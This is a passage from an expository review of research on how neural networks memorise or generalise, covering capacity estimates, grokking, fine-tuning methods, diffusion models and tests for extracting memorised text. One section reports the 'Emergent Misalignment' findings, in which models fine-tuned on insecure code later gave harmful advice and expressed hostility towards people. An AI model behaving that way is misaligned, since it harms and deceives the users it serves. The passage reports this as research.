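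If the same ratio held for a model with 8 billion parameters, it could memorise about 29 billion bits, or 3.6 gigabytes. Morris and colleagues mention a model of this size whose training data took up about 7 terabytes, roughly 2,000 times as much. Even with good compression, such a model could not store all its training data, but 3.6 gigabytes is still enough for several thousand novels. This is a long extrapolation from models with at most 20 million parameters, though.

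Morris and colleagues then switched to passages of web text with duplicates removed. Text has patterns, so a model can do well on it without storing each passage. With small datasets, the models mostly memorised, and unintended memorisation rose as the dataset grew. Predictions on unseen text got worse just before the dataset reached the model's capacity. Once the dataset held more information than the model could store, unintended memorisation fell and predictions on unseen text improved. The researchers suggest that a model without room to store each passage separately has to save space by recording what passages have in common. They connect this with grokking, a jump in accuracy on unseen data late in training.

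Even a model trained past its capacity memorised some passages, especially unusual ones. In a 20-million-parameter model trained on mostly English text, 17 of the 20 most memorised passages included Japanese, Chinese or Hebrew. The model could reproduce one Japanese passage in full from a single token.

The figure of 3.6 bits per parameter depends on the experiment. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) applied the same approach to random labels and found about 0.78. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) reports a lower bound of about 2 bits per parameter for LoRA adapters, which are small sets of parameters added to a model for fine-tuning. In experiments by Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li with facts about invented people, models stored about 2 bits per parameter after seeing each fact 1,000 times, but only 1 bit after 100 times.

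Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, think that earlier studies underestimated capacity because their training and tuning were limited. They searched hard for good training settings, showed models each fact up to 40,000 times, and looked for the smallest network that could learn a set of random facts perfectly. The required width grew only with the logarithm of the number of facts, up to nearly 50,000 facts. A slightly wider network could therefore learn many times more facts, but the table of numbers it uses to represent each entity also grew with the dataset. Because the result leaves out this table, it challenges the idea of a fixed number of bits per parameter less than the logarithmic growth suggests. All these experiments measure how much a particular training procedure stored, and a better procedure might store more.

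### How the reference changes the answer

Random strings have only one correct reference, but for real text researchers have to choose one, and their choice can change the result completely. Suppose the string in the earlier example comes from a medical report and the trained model gives it a probability of 2⁻¹⁰. The table shows the result with three possible references.

| Reference model | Probability it gives the string | Unintended memorisation |
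|---|---|---|
| Trained on general web text | 2⁻⁶⁰ | 50 bits |
| Trained on other medical reports | 2⁻²⁵ | 15 bits |
| Trained on the same report | 2⁻¹⁰ | 0 bits |

The trained model is the same in every row. With the general reference, 35 of the 50 bits reflect knowledge of how doctors write reports, which would also help with new reports. Ustaomeroglu, Xu and colleagues (2026) warn in *TRAP* that a model that has learned a task well can therefore appear to be memorising, even on text it has never seen. A reference trained on the same report causes the opposite error, because what both models have memorised counts as generalisation. For web text, Morris and colleagues used references trained on much more data, including the smaller dataset. These may have memorised some of the same passages, though probably few, given how much else they had to learn.

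Ustaomeroglu and colleagues propose splitting the data into two random halves, training a model on each in the same way, and using each model as the reference for the other. Patterns that appear in both halves help both models equally and cancel out, while patterns that appear in only one half remain. They show that the average result over many random splits equals counterfactual memorisation when performance is measured by log-probability. Counterfactual memorisation compares a model with references trained in the same way but without the example. Training two models takes far less compute than training 400, but the result for any single text is noisy.

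Definitions can also disagree about which examples a model has memorised. Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models*, imagine a German speaker and an English speaker who both learn a German paragraph by heart. The German speaker relies less on memory, because knowing the language helps them predict many of the words. A definition based only on whether they can recite the paragraph would miss this difference.

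Ghosh and colleagues found that the order in which a model memorised strings depended on the definition of memorisation. They trained a model with 7 billion parameters on strings from an artificial language and tracked three strings: one common, one less common and one rare. The first definition counted a string as memorised once the model's predictions of it passed a fixed threshold. By this definition, the model memorised the common string first, after 6 passes through the data, and the rare one last, after 12. The second definition compared the model with one that had never seen the string, and it reversed the order. The model had already learned from the other strings most of what it needed to predict the common one, so it took longer to gain an advantage from having seen that string.

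### Why accurate models may need to memorise

In experiments by Ghosh and colleagues, models had already memorised some training strings by the time they did best on unseen ones. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, had offered a theoretical reason to expect this in classification, where a model labels each example. He measures memorisation as the probability that a model labels an example correctly after training on it, minus the probability after training on the same data without that example. Zhang and colleagues later adapted this measure to text.

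The argument concerns long-tailed data, which contain a few common kinds of case and many rare ones. Suppose a model learns to name birds from 1,000 photographs, and 40 species appear in only one photograph each. Twenty of these species are uncommon, and each makes up one in 1,000 of the birds that people will later photograph. The other 20 are very rare, and each makes up one in 100,000. Suppose also that the model can name any of these 40 species only if it has stored the label of its one photograph. Storing the labels of the uncommon species raises accuracy on new photographs by 20 × 0.001, or 2 percentage points. Storing the labels of the very rare species adds only 20 × 0.00001, or 0.02 percentage points.

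A learner that knew which species were very rare could skip them with almost no loss of accuracy. But the learner has seen each of the 40 species exactly once, so it can't tell the very rare ones from the others. To gain the 2 points, it has to store all 40 labels, including 20 that will hardly ever help. Feldman proved more generally that every one-off example a learner fails to fit adds to its expected error. This increase depends on how much of the data consists of kinds that appear about once in a dataset of that size.

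Feldman's numerical example has 50,000 kinds of item, of which the second most common is half as frequent as the first, the third is a third as frequent as the first, and so on. In a training set of 50,000 examples, about 17% are the only one of their kind. With ten possible labels, the best possible learner errs about 15% of the time, and a learner that fails to fit the one-off examples has an error rate about 7 percentage points higher.

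Experiments with image classifiers support the argument. In *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, Feldman and Zhang (2020) found that networks memorised outliers and mislabelled images, but also training images that clearly improved accuracy on similar-looking test images. *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) reports that a classifier trained with a penalty that suppressed memorisation failed to learn classes with fewer than 80 training images. For larger classes, the penalty sometimes helped and sometimes did not. This pattern matches Feldman's theory, though the penalty may also have disrupted other kinds of learning.

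A network can also combine things it has memorised. Zhou, Ma and Ge (2025), in *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition*, trained networks to give the sum of three handwritten digits. They also included unfamiliar characters, each of which appeared only once in training. Networks that processed each image separately before combining the results could handle new combinations with two of these characters if they had memorised the training data. Networks trained in a way that discouraged memorisation did much worse, as did networks without this structure. Correct answers on the new combinations therefore depended on both memorised examples and a general procedure.

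Feldman's argument applies only when the rest of the data helps little with a rare case. For example, a learner has to see a bird's name at least once because the name is largely arbitrary, but a learner that can carry digits in addition can work out a particular sum without having seen or stored it.

### Looking for a definition of conceptual generalisation

Morris and colleagues define generalisation as what remains after subtracting unintended memorisation. This remainder includes any rule the model has learned, but also spelling, stock phrases and well-known facts. A model could therefore score highly on it without having any concept that works in new settings, so conceptual generalisation needs a separate definition.

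One possible definition of a concept is a short description of data. The algorithmic (or Kolmogorov) complexity of a piece of data is the length of the shortest program that produces it. Listing the 10,000 answers in the table of sums from 0 to 99 takes about 76,000 bits, since each answer has 199 possible values. For numbers up to 999, the table takes about 11 million bits. A program that adds by carrying takes perhaps a few hundred bits, and it stays the same length however large the numbers become. On this view, a learner has the concept of addition if what it has learned amounts to something like the short program.

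This definition has several difficulties. No general procedure can find the shortest program for every piece of data, so researchers can only show that some program is short enough to beat a table. A network's parameter count is also the same whether it has learned a table or a rule, and nobody knows how to work out the shortest description of what the network does. Many ordinary concepts also have no short definition. People recognise games and furniture easily, but find it very hard to state a rule that covers every case of either.

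A related measure applies to tasks. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet defines the generalisation difficulty of a task as

GD = H(*S* | *T*) / H(*S*)

Here *T* is the shortest program that does as well as possible on the training cases, and *S* is the shortest program that reaches a required score on the test. H(*S*) is the length of *S*, and H(*S* | *T*) is the number of bits needed to write *S* given *T*. The result is close to 0 if the simplest way to handle the training cases also works on the test, and close to 1 if *T* is almost no help in writing *S*.

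Suppose a learner has seen only sums without a carry, such as 23 + 45, and the test includes sums that need one. The shortest program for the training cases adds each column separately. If a program with carrying is 400 bits long, and turning the simpler program into it takes 100 bits, the difficulty is 100/400 = 0.25. If the training cases include carrying, the shortest program for them is already the right one, and the difficulty is close to 0 even when the test numbers are much longer.

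That second result shows a limitation of the formula, since the models that Barman and colleagues tested failed on longer numbers. The formula describes how far the test lies from the training data for a learner that always finds the shortest program, which neural networks do not reliably do. It can show that a test requires more than repeating what worked in training, but not how a model passed it.

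Both measures also depend on the language the programs are written in. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a critique written as a dialogue, raises this problem for Chollet's formula. It acknowledges that researchers could agree on a language with as little built-in information as possible, and suggests that Chollet uses algorithmic complexity more as an inspiration than as a foundation.

The choice of language matters because, as Kripke pointed out, a finite set of observations fits many rules. If a learner has seen 9,000 of the 10,000 sums in the table, the data allows any of 199 answers for each of the other 1,000, so there are 199¹⁰⁰⁰ ways to complete the table. To pick out the right one, the learner needs a preference among rules that the data doesn't supply. *Model-agnostic Measure of Generalization Difficulty* (2023) measures how hard it is to generalise by the amount of information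 in such preferences. If all the completions were equally plausible, the learner would need about 7,600 bits of this information.

A preference for short programs can fill this gap only if the language makes addition simple to write. A program that adds by carrying is then probably far shorter than any program that gets the 9,000 sums right and the rest wrong. But if the language had "quus" as a basic operation and no simple way to write "plus", the program for quus would be shorter.

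No formula determines whether a model has a concept. In practice, researchers use a behavioural definition, under which a rule or concept should still work when the surface features of a case change. This definition is less precise than a formula because someone has to decide which features count as surface features and how much to change them.

### Block's lookup table

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block argued that intelligence depends on how a machine produces its answers as well as on what they are. He imagined a machine that holds a sensible typed conversation for an hour, as in the test that Alan Turing had proposed for machine intelligence. Only finitely many conversations fit into an hour, so programmers could in principle write down all the sensible ones in advance. Whenever the judge types something, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins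 the same way as the present one and types its next line. The machine would behave just like an intelligent person, but Block thought it had no more intelligence than a toaster, because its programmers had done all the thinking.

The usual reply is that no such machine could exist. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, there are 50,000²⁰, or about 10⁹⁴, possible 20-word prompts, while the observable universe has only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Most of these prompts are nonsense, but the table would still be too large without them. If only ten words made sense at each position, there would still be 10²⁰ prompts. At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with a trillion parameters could memorise 3.6 × 10¹² bits, which is almost 30 million times too few even if each answer took only one bit. *There Can Be No Turing-Test-Passing Memorizing Machines* (Shieber, 2014) makes a detailed argument of this kind.

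Block's argument was about what intelligence is, so the machine only had to be conceivable. The size reply is more useful for real models. A model that answers a wide and unpredictable range of prompts well can't be looking up each whole prompt in a table, so it must be using something that many prompts share. But that could be a large stock of templates, or stored examples and a way of comparing new cases with them, and neither amounts to a concept. The reply also doesn't help with a short, fixed test, since a table of 1,000 entries could pass a test of 1,000 known questions.

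## Experiments that train models to memorise or to generalise

When researchers choose all of a model's training data, they know which answers it could have stored. They can also change one thing at a time, such as the labels or the number of examples, and see the effect. This is the most direct way to find out what causes a model to memorise or to generalise. However, most of these experiments use small networks or artificial tasks, and larger models may behave differently.

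### Learning meaningless labels

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) ran an influential experiment, reported in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*. They trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, such as frogs and trucks. They then gave every training image a random label and trained the same networks again with the same settings. A frog might now be labelled "truck", and no rule connected the images with their labels, so there was nothing to generalise. The table shows the results for three kinds of network.

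| Network | Labels | Accuracy on training images | Accuracy on new images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception (small version) | True | 100% | 85.8% |
| Inception (small version) | Random | 100% | 9.8% |
| AlexNet (small version) | True | 100% | 76.1% |
| AlexNet (small version) | Random | 99.8% | 9.9% |
| Simple three-layer network | True | 100% | 52.4% |
| Simple three-layer network | Random | 100% | 10.5% |

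With random labels, the networks could only memorise, and they did so almost perfectly. On new images, they did no better than the 10% accuracy expected from guessing. Memorising didn't take much longer than learning the true labels.

These networks generalised well from true labels even though they were able to memorise their examples. This doesn't fit the explanation many researchers had given for good results on new data, which was that a model too simple to memorise its examples has to find a pattern in them. Standard measures against overfitting don't explain the results either, since Inception reached 85.8% without them and 89.1% with two of them. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) still treats the combination of good generalisation and the capacity to memorise as a puzzle for theories of learning. So a model with enough capacity to memorise all its training data may still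 have learned a pattern.

The same network can also memorise and generalise at once. When Zhang and colleagues randomised only some of the labels, the networks still fitted all of them, and accuracy on new images fell steadily as the share of random labels rose. The networks were evidently learning the pattern in the true labels while memorising the false ones.

*What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020) reports that networks that had first memorised random labels sometimes did better when they later trained on new images, because they had also learned properties of the original images. In other cases they did worse, because their later layers had become too specialised.

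### Grokking

If the data do follow a rule, a network may find it long after it has memorised the examples. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) named this delay "grokking". They trained small networks on tables of arithmetic in which each number was a separate symbol, with no indication of its size. In one run, a network learned division in clock arithmetic with 97 numbers, from half of the possible equations. It got nearly all of those right within 1,000 training steps, but needed almost a million steps to do as well on the other half. It showed hardly any sign of generalising for the first 100,000 steps, so anyone who tested it at that point would have concluded that it could only memorise.

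In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out what a network of this kind had learned. Its task was addition modulo 113, in which counting returns to 0 after 112, so 100 + 50 gives 150 − 113 = 37. They trained the network on 30% of the 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible sums. Accuracy on these sums quickly rose to 100%, but accuracy on the rest stayed low until about 10,000 passes through the training data, when it climbed to nearly 100%.

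The network turned out to be adding angles. Its procedure has three steps:

1. It turns each number *a* into the angle *wa*, where *w* = 2π*k*/113 and *k* is a whole number, and represents the angle by its sine and cosine.
2. It combines the sines and cosines of the two numbers to get those of their sum, using identities from school trigonometry such as cos(*wa* + *wb*) = cos(*wa*)cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*)sin(*wb*).
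3. It scores every possible answer *c* by cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)), which has its highest value, 1, when *c* is correct. A full turn of the circle changes nothing, so 150 and 37 count as the same number.

With *k* = 1 alone, the right answer, 37, would score 1, and the wrong answer 38 would score 0.998. The network avoided this near-tie by adding the scores for five values of *k*: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five count equally, 37 scores 5 and 38 scores about −2.

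Nanda and colleagues tested this explanation by removing parts of the computation. Removing the five key frequencies (the values of *k*) reduced the network's accuracy to chance, while removing all the others improved its performance slightly. This is strong evidence that the network learned a rule, though the rule is limited because the network has no symbol for any number above 112. Other networks may solve the same task differently. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes earlier work in which changing the training settings led to different mechanisms.

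Because Nanda and colleagues knew the procedure, they could also follow it during training. The network first memorised its examples, then gradually built the trigonometric procedure while its accuracy on new sums was still low. That accuracy jumped only in the last phase, when the memorised examples faded. So for much of training the network contained both a partial table of memorised answers and a working rule, and the held-out test did not reveal the rule until the table had weakened.

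### Why the rule wins, and when it doesn't

Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, attribute the late jump in test accuracy to competition between two circuits, parts of a network's computation that carry out an identifiable function. One circuit memorises and the other generalises. Training favours confident right answers, which usually require large parameters, but a common setting called weight decay constantly shrinks the parameters. A circuit is more efficient if it gives equally confident answers with smaller parameters, and training with weight decay gradually shifts towards the more efficient circuit. On this account, the network memorises first because that is quicker to learn, and changes over later because the generalising circuit is more efficient.

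The size of the training set matters because a memorising circuit has to store something extra for every new example, whereas a rule already covers it. Memorising should therefore be more efficient below some critical number of examples. Varma and colleagues used this to predict two previously unreported effects. A network that has already found the rule should lose it if training continues on a small enough subset of the same data. Near the critical size, the two circuits should end up about equally strong and give middling accuracy. Both effects appeared in their experiments, with one network levelling off at 83% accuracy on unseen cases. The first result is especially telling because the network lost the rule without seeing any new examples.

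Weight decay can't be the whole explanation. Nanda and colleagues saw no grokking without this kind of regularisation, but Power and colleagues used no weight decay in their million-step run. Generalisation also doesn't have to lag behind memorisation. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) removed the delay from arithmetic tasks and produced one in tasks with images, language and molecules. Sometimes networks don't generalise at all during training. For the formula *x*³ + *xy*² + *y*, Power and colleagues' networks only memorised the training examples in the time available, even when trained on 95% of the table.

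The size of the model affects the race as well. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* measured two speeds in small language-model-style networks of many sizes. The first was how long a network took to generalise on division in clock arithmetic. The second was how long it took to memorise an equally large set of random answers. The results fell into three ranges:

- The smallest networks learned neither the training examples nor the rule.
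- Medium-sized networks learned the rule with no delay, even when they had enough capacity to memorise all the examples.
- Large networks memorised first and generalised later, which is grokking.

Larger networks memorised and generalised faster, but the time they needed to memorise fell more steeply. That time depended mainly on how much of the network's capacity the data would fill. According to the formula fitted to the results, a network needs about 37 passes to memorise data that fill a tenth of its capacity, and about 3,100 passes if they fill half. Grokking began at roughly the network size where memorising became faster than generalising. Across ten versions of the task, the predicted and observed sizes had a rank correlation of 0.988, although grokking typically began in networks about 32% smaller than predicted. The fitted formulas also implied that no network of any size would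 grok consistently in clock arithmetic with more than about 168 numbers. In practice, a few networks did so with 173, 181 and 191 numbers, but none did with 193, 197 or 199.

In Morris and colleagues' experiments with web text, models began to generalise better once the data exceeded their capacity. In clock arithmetic, however, medium-sized networks learned the rule directly even though they had spare capacity. A simple rule may be quicker to find than the many loose regularities of ordinary text. Nobody has yet measured the two speeds for a large language model, and even in these small networks the exact numbers changed with the training settings.

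### Memorising first and understanding later

In grokking, memorised answers fade once the model relies on the rule, but memorised facts can become material for later learning. In *Rote Learning Considered Useful*, Wu, Das and colleagues (2025) invented 100 pairs of names for each of five relations, such as a mother and her child or a book and its author. In the first phase, they trained a language model with 1.5 billion parameters on each pair 20 times, with the two names joined only by a new, meaningless symbol. A training example might be "Gene Finley", the symbol, and then "Cody Ross", with nothing to indicate that one was the other's mother.

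In the second phase, the researchers trained the model once on 50 of the 100 pairs with an ordinary question, such as "Who is Gene Finley's mother?" They then asked the same question about the other 50 pairs, all of which the model had memorised but never seen with that question. The average probability that the model gave to the right name rose from 0.18 to 0.79. On unrelated questions, the probability of the memorised name did not change, so the model wasn't just producing that name whenever it saw the other name in the pair.

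More memorising led to better generalisation. For books and authors, the model correctly answered 35% of reworded questions after reading the pairs three times in the first phase, and 98% after reading them 20 times. After thorough memorising, training on one pair with one question, repeated eight times, was enough to reach about 75%. The model could also answer in German, Spanish, Chinese and Japanese, though it had trained on the question only in English. Seven other models, with up to 14 billion parameters, improved in the same way.

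The models had learned what a mother or an author is long before the experiment. The second phase probably taught them that the new symbol stood for a relation they already knew, which would explain why one example could be enough. This fits Ausubel's account of meaningful learning, in which a learner connects new material to existing knowledge, except that here the models made the connection after the rote learning.

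The stored facts were much less useful for reasoning. After training on some reversed questions, such as who someone's child is, the model correctly answered only 26% of the other reversed questions. Its accuracy on questions that required combining two facts, such as where someone's child had studied, rose from 14% to 36% with the most memorising. Accuracy reached 95% when both facts were in the prompt. The model had therefore learned facts in a form that survived rewording and often translation, but it could not combine them reliably.

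### Imitating answers or finding them

Developers can fine-tune a model in two main ways. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to reproduce example answers. In reinforcement learning (RL), it produces its own answers, and training makes the ones that earn a reward more likely. *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) compared the two by changing the rules of a task after training.

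The first task was a card game in which the player combines four cards to make 24. During training, the jack, queen and king all counted as 10. In the test, they counted as 11, 12 and 13, and the prompt stated this. The second task was finding a route through a city. The model trained with compass directions such as "north" and then had to use "left" and "right". The model, a version of Llama with 11 billion parameters, had some supervised training first. The table shows its results under the new rules before and after further training with each method, using the same amount of computation for both.

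| Task under the new rules | Before | After more SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card game, cards described in text | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Card game, cards shown in an image | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| Navigation, text (correct steps) | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Navigation, images (correct steps) | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |

Supervised training made the model worse at every task under the new rules, and RL made it better. But RL added only about three points in the card game, and much of its benefit depended on letting the model check and revise its answers. Accuracy under the new rules rose by 0.5 points with one round of checking and by 6 points with ten. RL also failed if the model had no supervised training beforehand, or too much of it.

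Chu and colleagues claim more in their title than their experiment shows. They define memorisation as producing near-exact copies of training examples, but they measured how well the model coped with a changed rule. A model can fail that test without copying anything. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (Lin, Sang and colleagues, 2025) showed this by giving models the new rules in the prompt but scoring their answers by the old ones. On a box-pushing puzzle, and for one of two models on the card game, the scores were nearly as high as on the original task. The models could still solve new puzzles, but they were ignoring the part of the prompt that had never varied during training.

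Lin and colleagues largely solved the problem by varying that part. They trained models on several values for the face cards, and on puzzles where random words stood for the four moves, and the models then followed new rules much better. This variation was not enough for harder puzzles, such as larger grids or five cards instead of four. Models trained only on final answers did badly on these, while models trained on worked solutions did considerably better. The worked solutions came from a model that had already had RL on the same task, so the experiment did not fully separate the two methods.

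*Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) points out that the studies behind the slogan trained models under different conditions. For example, Chu and colleagues did not train on long worked solutions, and another team trained only briefly. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, note that RL also gets more data in a typical comparison, learning from eight attempts at each question while SFT learns from a single correct solution. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics and tested it on other kinds of reasoning, where RL raised the average score from 33.8 to 43.8.

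Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) generalised less well than reinforcement learning (RL) when it used one solution per question. It did almost as well as RL with about 39,000 correct solutions, as many as RL had used, and about as well with all 138,000 attempts, including some 98,000 that ended in a wrong answer. It did better than RL when 90% of the attempts came from the RL-trained model and 10% from a larger one. The extra data contained more of the rare solution methods, which the model then used on other tasks. This resembles Feldman's argument that rare examples can matter for accuracy on new cases.

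The best training data again came mostly from a model that had gone through RL, so RL may still be needed to find good solutions. But a model trained to imitate those solutions can generalise from them if the examples are varied enough. The original difference seems to come at least as much from the training data as from the training method.

### Narrow training that changes a model broadly

Fine-tuning can also generalise in ways nobody intended. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models on coding requests, each paired with code that contained a security flaw and no warning about it. In conversations unrelated to code, the models then sometimes gave harmful advice or expressed hostility towards people. They can't have copied this behaviour from the fine-tuning examples, which were all about coding.

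In a control experiment, the requests asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as a class on computer security, and similar training did not have this broad effect. The code was insecure in both cases, but writing it amounted to deceiving the user only in the original experiment. This suggests that the models in that experiment had learned something closer to a trait, such as a willingness to harm people, than a habit of writing bad code. They had probably learned about characters with such traits in their earlier training, and fine-tuning made them more likely to act like one.

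Whether this happens seems to depend on the state of the model. In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) repeated the insecure-code fine-tuning on versions of Olmo 3 saved at different points during pre-training, the first and longest stage of training. They then asked the models to choose between answers to everyday questions, including one from a person who has had enough of their husband. The same fine-tuning made some versions more likely to choose a harmful answer and others slightly less likely.

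### Abilities that come and go during pre-training

Wen and colleagues found similar swings in simpler tests. In one, the prompt lists solved sums whose answers are 1, 2, 3 and so on, and ends with an unsolved sum that breaks the sequence, such as 68 − 60. A model that follows the pattern gives the next number, while one that does the subtraction gives 8. The 32-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3 got 81% of these questions right after training on 2.17 trillion tokens, 0% after 2.19 trillion and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion.

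A model that takes the shortcut of continuing a sequence in the prompt hasn't necessarily memorised anything from its training data. Another test comes closer to measuring memorisation. The prompt contains film reviews with the labels reversed, so that "a great movie" counts as negative, and the model has to label a new review in the same way. To succeed, it has to use the examples in the prompt (in-context learning) and override the link between praise and "positive" that it learned in training. Here too, the models repeatedly switched between following the examples and relying on the learned link.

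Several simple explanations for the swings failed. Scores on ordinary tests stayed steady over the same period, so the models had not become worse in general. A single further training step hardly changed the results, and averaging five versions of the model reduced the swings but did not remove them. Wen and colleagues suggest that shallow and general circuits compete for limited capacity, and that the most recent training data affect which dominates. To test this, they continued training on data that had previously been followed by either pattern-matching or real subtraction. Each set of data moved the model towards the behaviour it had preceded and kept it there. This supports their explanation, but they tested it on only one kind of question.

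In the clock-arithmetic experiments, a network usually kept the rule once it had found it, unless researchers cut its training data. Olmo 3 kept switching even though its training data came from the same random mixture throughout. The larger version generalised more often than the one with 7 billion parameters, and it failed on harder tasks. Even larger models might be steadier, but outsiders can't check because the companies that build the leading ones generally keep their training data and intermediate versions private. Until someone checks, testing a single saved version gives only weak evidence about whether a model has learned to generalise, because a version saved slightly earlier or later might give the opposite result.

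### Image generators

Many image generators are diffusion models, which learn to remove noise added to training images and create a picture by starting from pure noise and removing it step by step. *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models* trained diffusion models on increasingly large sets of pictures and compared every generated image with its nearest match in the training set. Models trained on few images reproduced them, but as the sets grew, the models began to produce new images instead. Around this transition, some models repeatedly produced the same image even though it wasn't in the training data, so these images are hard to class as either copies or new creations. Models with more parameters needed more training images before they stopped copying.

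Whether a model memorises also depends on how long it is trained. In *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize* (2025), Tony Bonnaire and colleagues found that models began to produce good new images after roughly the same amount of training, however many training images they had. They began to copy training images later, after an amount of training that grew in proportion to the number of images. A developer with a large training set can therefore stop training once the model produces good images, well before it starts to copy.

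This is the opposite order from grokking, where networks memorise first, probably because networks can learn what faces or churches have in common more easily than the exact details of each picture, but can memorise a table of sums faster than they can learn the rule behind it. The order doesn't seem to depend on the type of model. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) trained a diffusion model to add numbers in clock arithmetic and give the answers as images. The model showed grokking and solved the sums with the same kind of trigonometry that Nanda and colleagues had found.

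## Comparing outputs with the training data

Outsiders can't retrain most foundation models or choose their training data, but they can sometimes look at that data. The simplest way to use it is to give the model the beginning of a training passage, often 50 tokens, and check whether it continues with the same text. Researchers call this extraction and often treat success as proof that the model memorised the passage.

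That conclusion can be wrong, because models also reproduce text they were not trained on. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization from First Principles*, illustrate this with a deliberately extreme case. They gave OLMo 2 32B Instruct, a chat model with public training data, 3,000 Wikipedia passages from that data and told it to repeat each one word for word. It repeated 70.1% of them exactly. It also repeated 70.6% of 3,000 passages written after its training cutoff, because it was copying from the prompt.

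A published method has the same weakness. Schwarzschild's test runs an automated search for a prompt that makes a model produce a given text, and counts the text as memorised if the prompt is shorter than the text. Cooper and colleagues tested Llama 2 13B with a slightly looser criterion for success, and found such a prompt for the ice hockey player Wayne Gretzky's line "You miss 100% of the shots you don't take". But they also found one, containing several of the target's words, for a sentence that the basketball player Jalen Brunson spoke at the 2026 NBA Finals, long after the model's training had ended. Llama 2 may well have memorised Gretzky's much-quoted line, but the search can't establish that.

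### Scoring seen and unseen passages

Cooper and colleagues therefore propose a matched comparison, which scores training passages against similar passages that the model never saw. It has four steps:

1. Choose unseen passages, called controls, with the same source, format and length as the training passages.
2. Score every passage in the same way, for example by the probability that the model gives to its ending after its beginning.
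3. Choose an acceptable false-positive rate, which is the share of unseen passages that the test would wrongly label as memorised, and use the controls' scores to set a threshold.
4. Label a training passage as memorised only if its score is above the threshold.

Suppose there are 999 controls and the acceptable rate is 1%. Adding the passage under test makes 1,000 scores to rank. If the model never saw the passage, and the passage is otherwise like the controls, its score is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places, so it has a 1% chance of ranking in the top ten. To rank there, it must score higher than the tenth-highest control. That control's score is therefore the threshold, and a tie does not count.

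With *N* controls and a false-positive rate of α, the threshold is the *K*th-highest control score, where *K* is α(*N* + 1) rounded down. A lower false-positive rate requires more controls. With 99 controls, the lowest possible rate is 1%. The rate applies to each passage separately, so testing 10,000 unseen passages at 1% would produce about 100 false alarms.

This procedure handles the "repeat after me" prompt without a special rule. The controls score as high as the training passages, which raises the threshold, so the test provides no evidence of memorisation.

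Cooper and colleagues then tested the base version of OLMo 2 32B, which has had no chat training, on 5,000 Wikipedia passages from its training data and 5,000 from entries dated after its cutoff. Each passage had a 50-token beginning and an ending of 10 or 50 tokens. The first two rows of the table show how often the model produced the exact ending when it always chose the most probable next token. The other rows use the probability of the ending as the score, with a false-positive rate of about 0.1%.

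| | 10-token endings | 50-token endings |
|---|---|---|
| Training passages reproduced exactly | 7.54% | 0.74% |
| False-positive floor, from unseen passages | 1.84% | 0.04% |
| Probability an ending must exceed | 0.95 | 0.0000089 |
| Training passages above that threshold, minus the false-positive rate | 1.06% | 2.64% |

For the short endings, predictability alone could account for about a quarter of the apparent memorisation (a floor of 1.84%, compared with 7.54%). The comparison does not show which reproduced passages make up that quarter.

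After the matched comparison, long endings provide more evidence of memorisation than short ones, even though the model exactly reproduces ten times as many short endings. A capable model can often guess ten tokens, so a short ending is evidence of memorisation only if the model is almost certain of it. Hardly any unseen 50-token ending reaches a probability of even nine in a million, so a long ending can be evidence at a much lower probability.

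### Memorised books

Cooper and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 70B on four books from its training data, using a later book by the same author as the control for each. They moved through each book in overlapping stretches of 50 tokens and scored each stretch given the 50 tokens before it. They removed the control books' quotations from older works, such as the lines of Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven" in *Sunrise on the Reaping*, because the model had probably seen those quotations elsewhere. They then used the highest score in the control book as the threshold.

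| Book in the training data | Unseen control | Share of the book above the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| *The Da Vinci Code* | *The Secret of Secrets* | 68.5% |
| *The Hunger Games* | *Sunrise on the Reaping* | 53.3% |
| *We Were Eight Years in Power* | *The Message* | 31.3% |
| *Killer Instinct* | *The Oligarch's Daughter* | Almost none |

The thresholds ranged from 10⁻²⁷ to 10⁻²¹. A 50-token passage has a probability of 10⁻²¹ if the model gives each token a probability of about 0.38, which is a good prediction for original prose. No passage of the control books' own prose scored above 10⁻²¹. But the overlapping stretches are not independent, so the false-positive rate of this version of the test is unknown.

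A memorised passage may also be practically impossible to extract from the model. At a probability of 10⁻²¹, a user would need about 3 × 10²¹ attempts for a 95% chance of seeing the passage once. At a thousand attempts per second, that would take nearly seven times the age of the universe. If attempts are limited to 100,000, the share of *The Da Vinci Code* that a user could expect to extract word for word falls from 68.5% to 12.3%. Cooper and colleagues would reserve the term "extractable memorisation" for passages that exceed the threshold and also appear within a realistic number of attempts.

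### Why a failed test proves little

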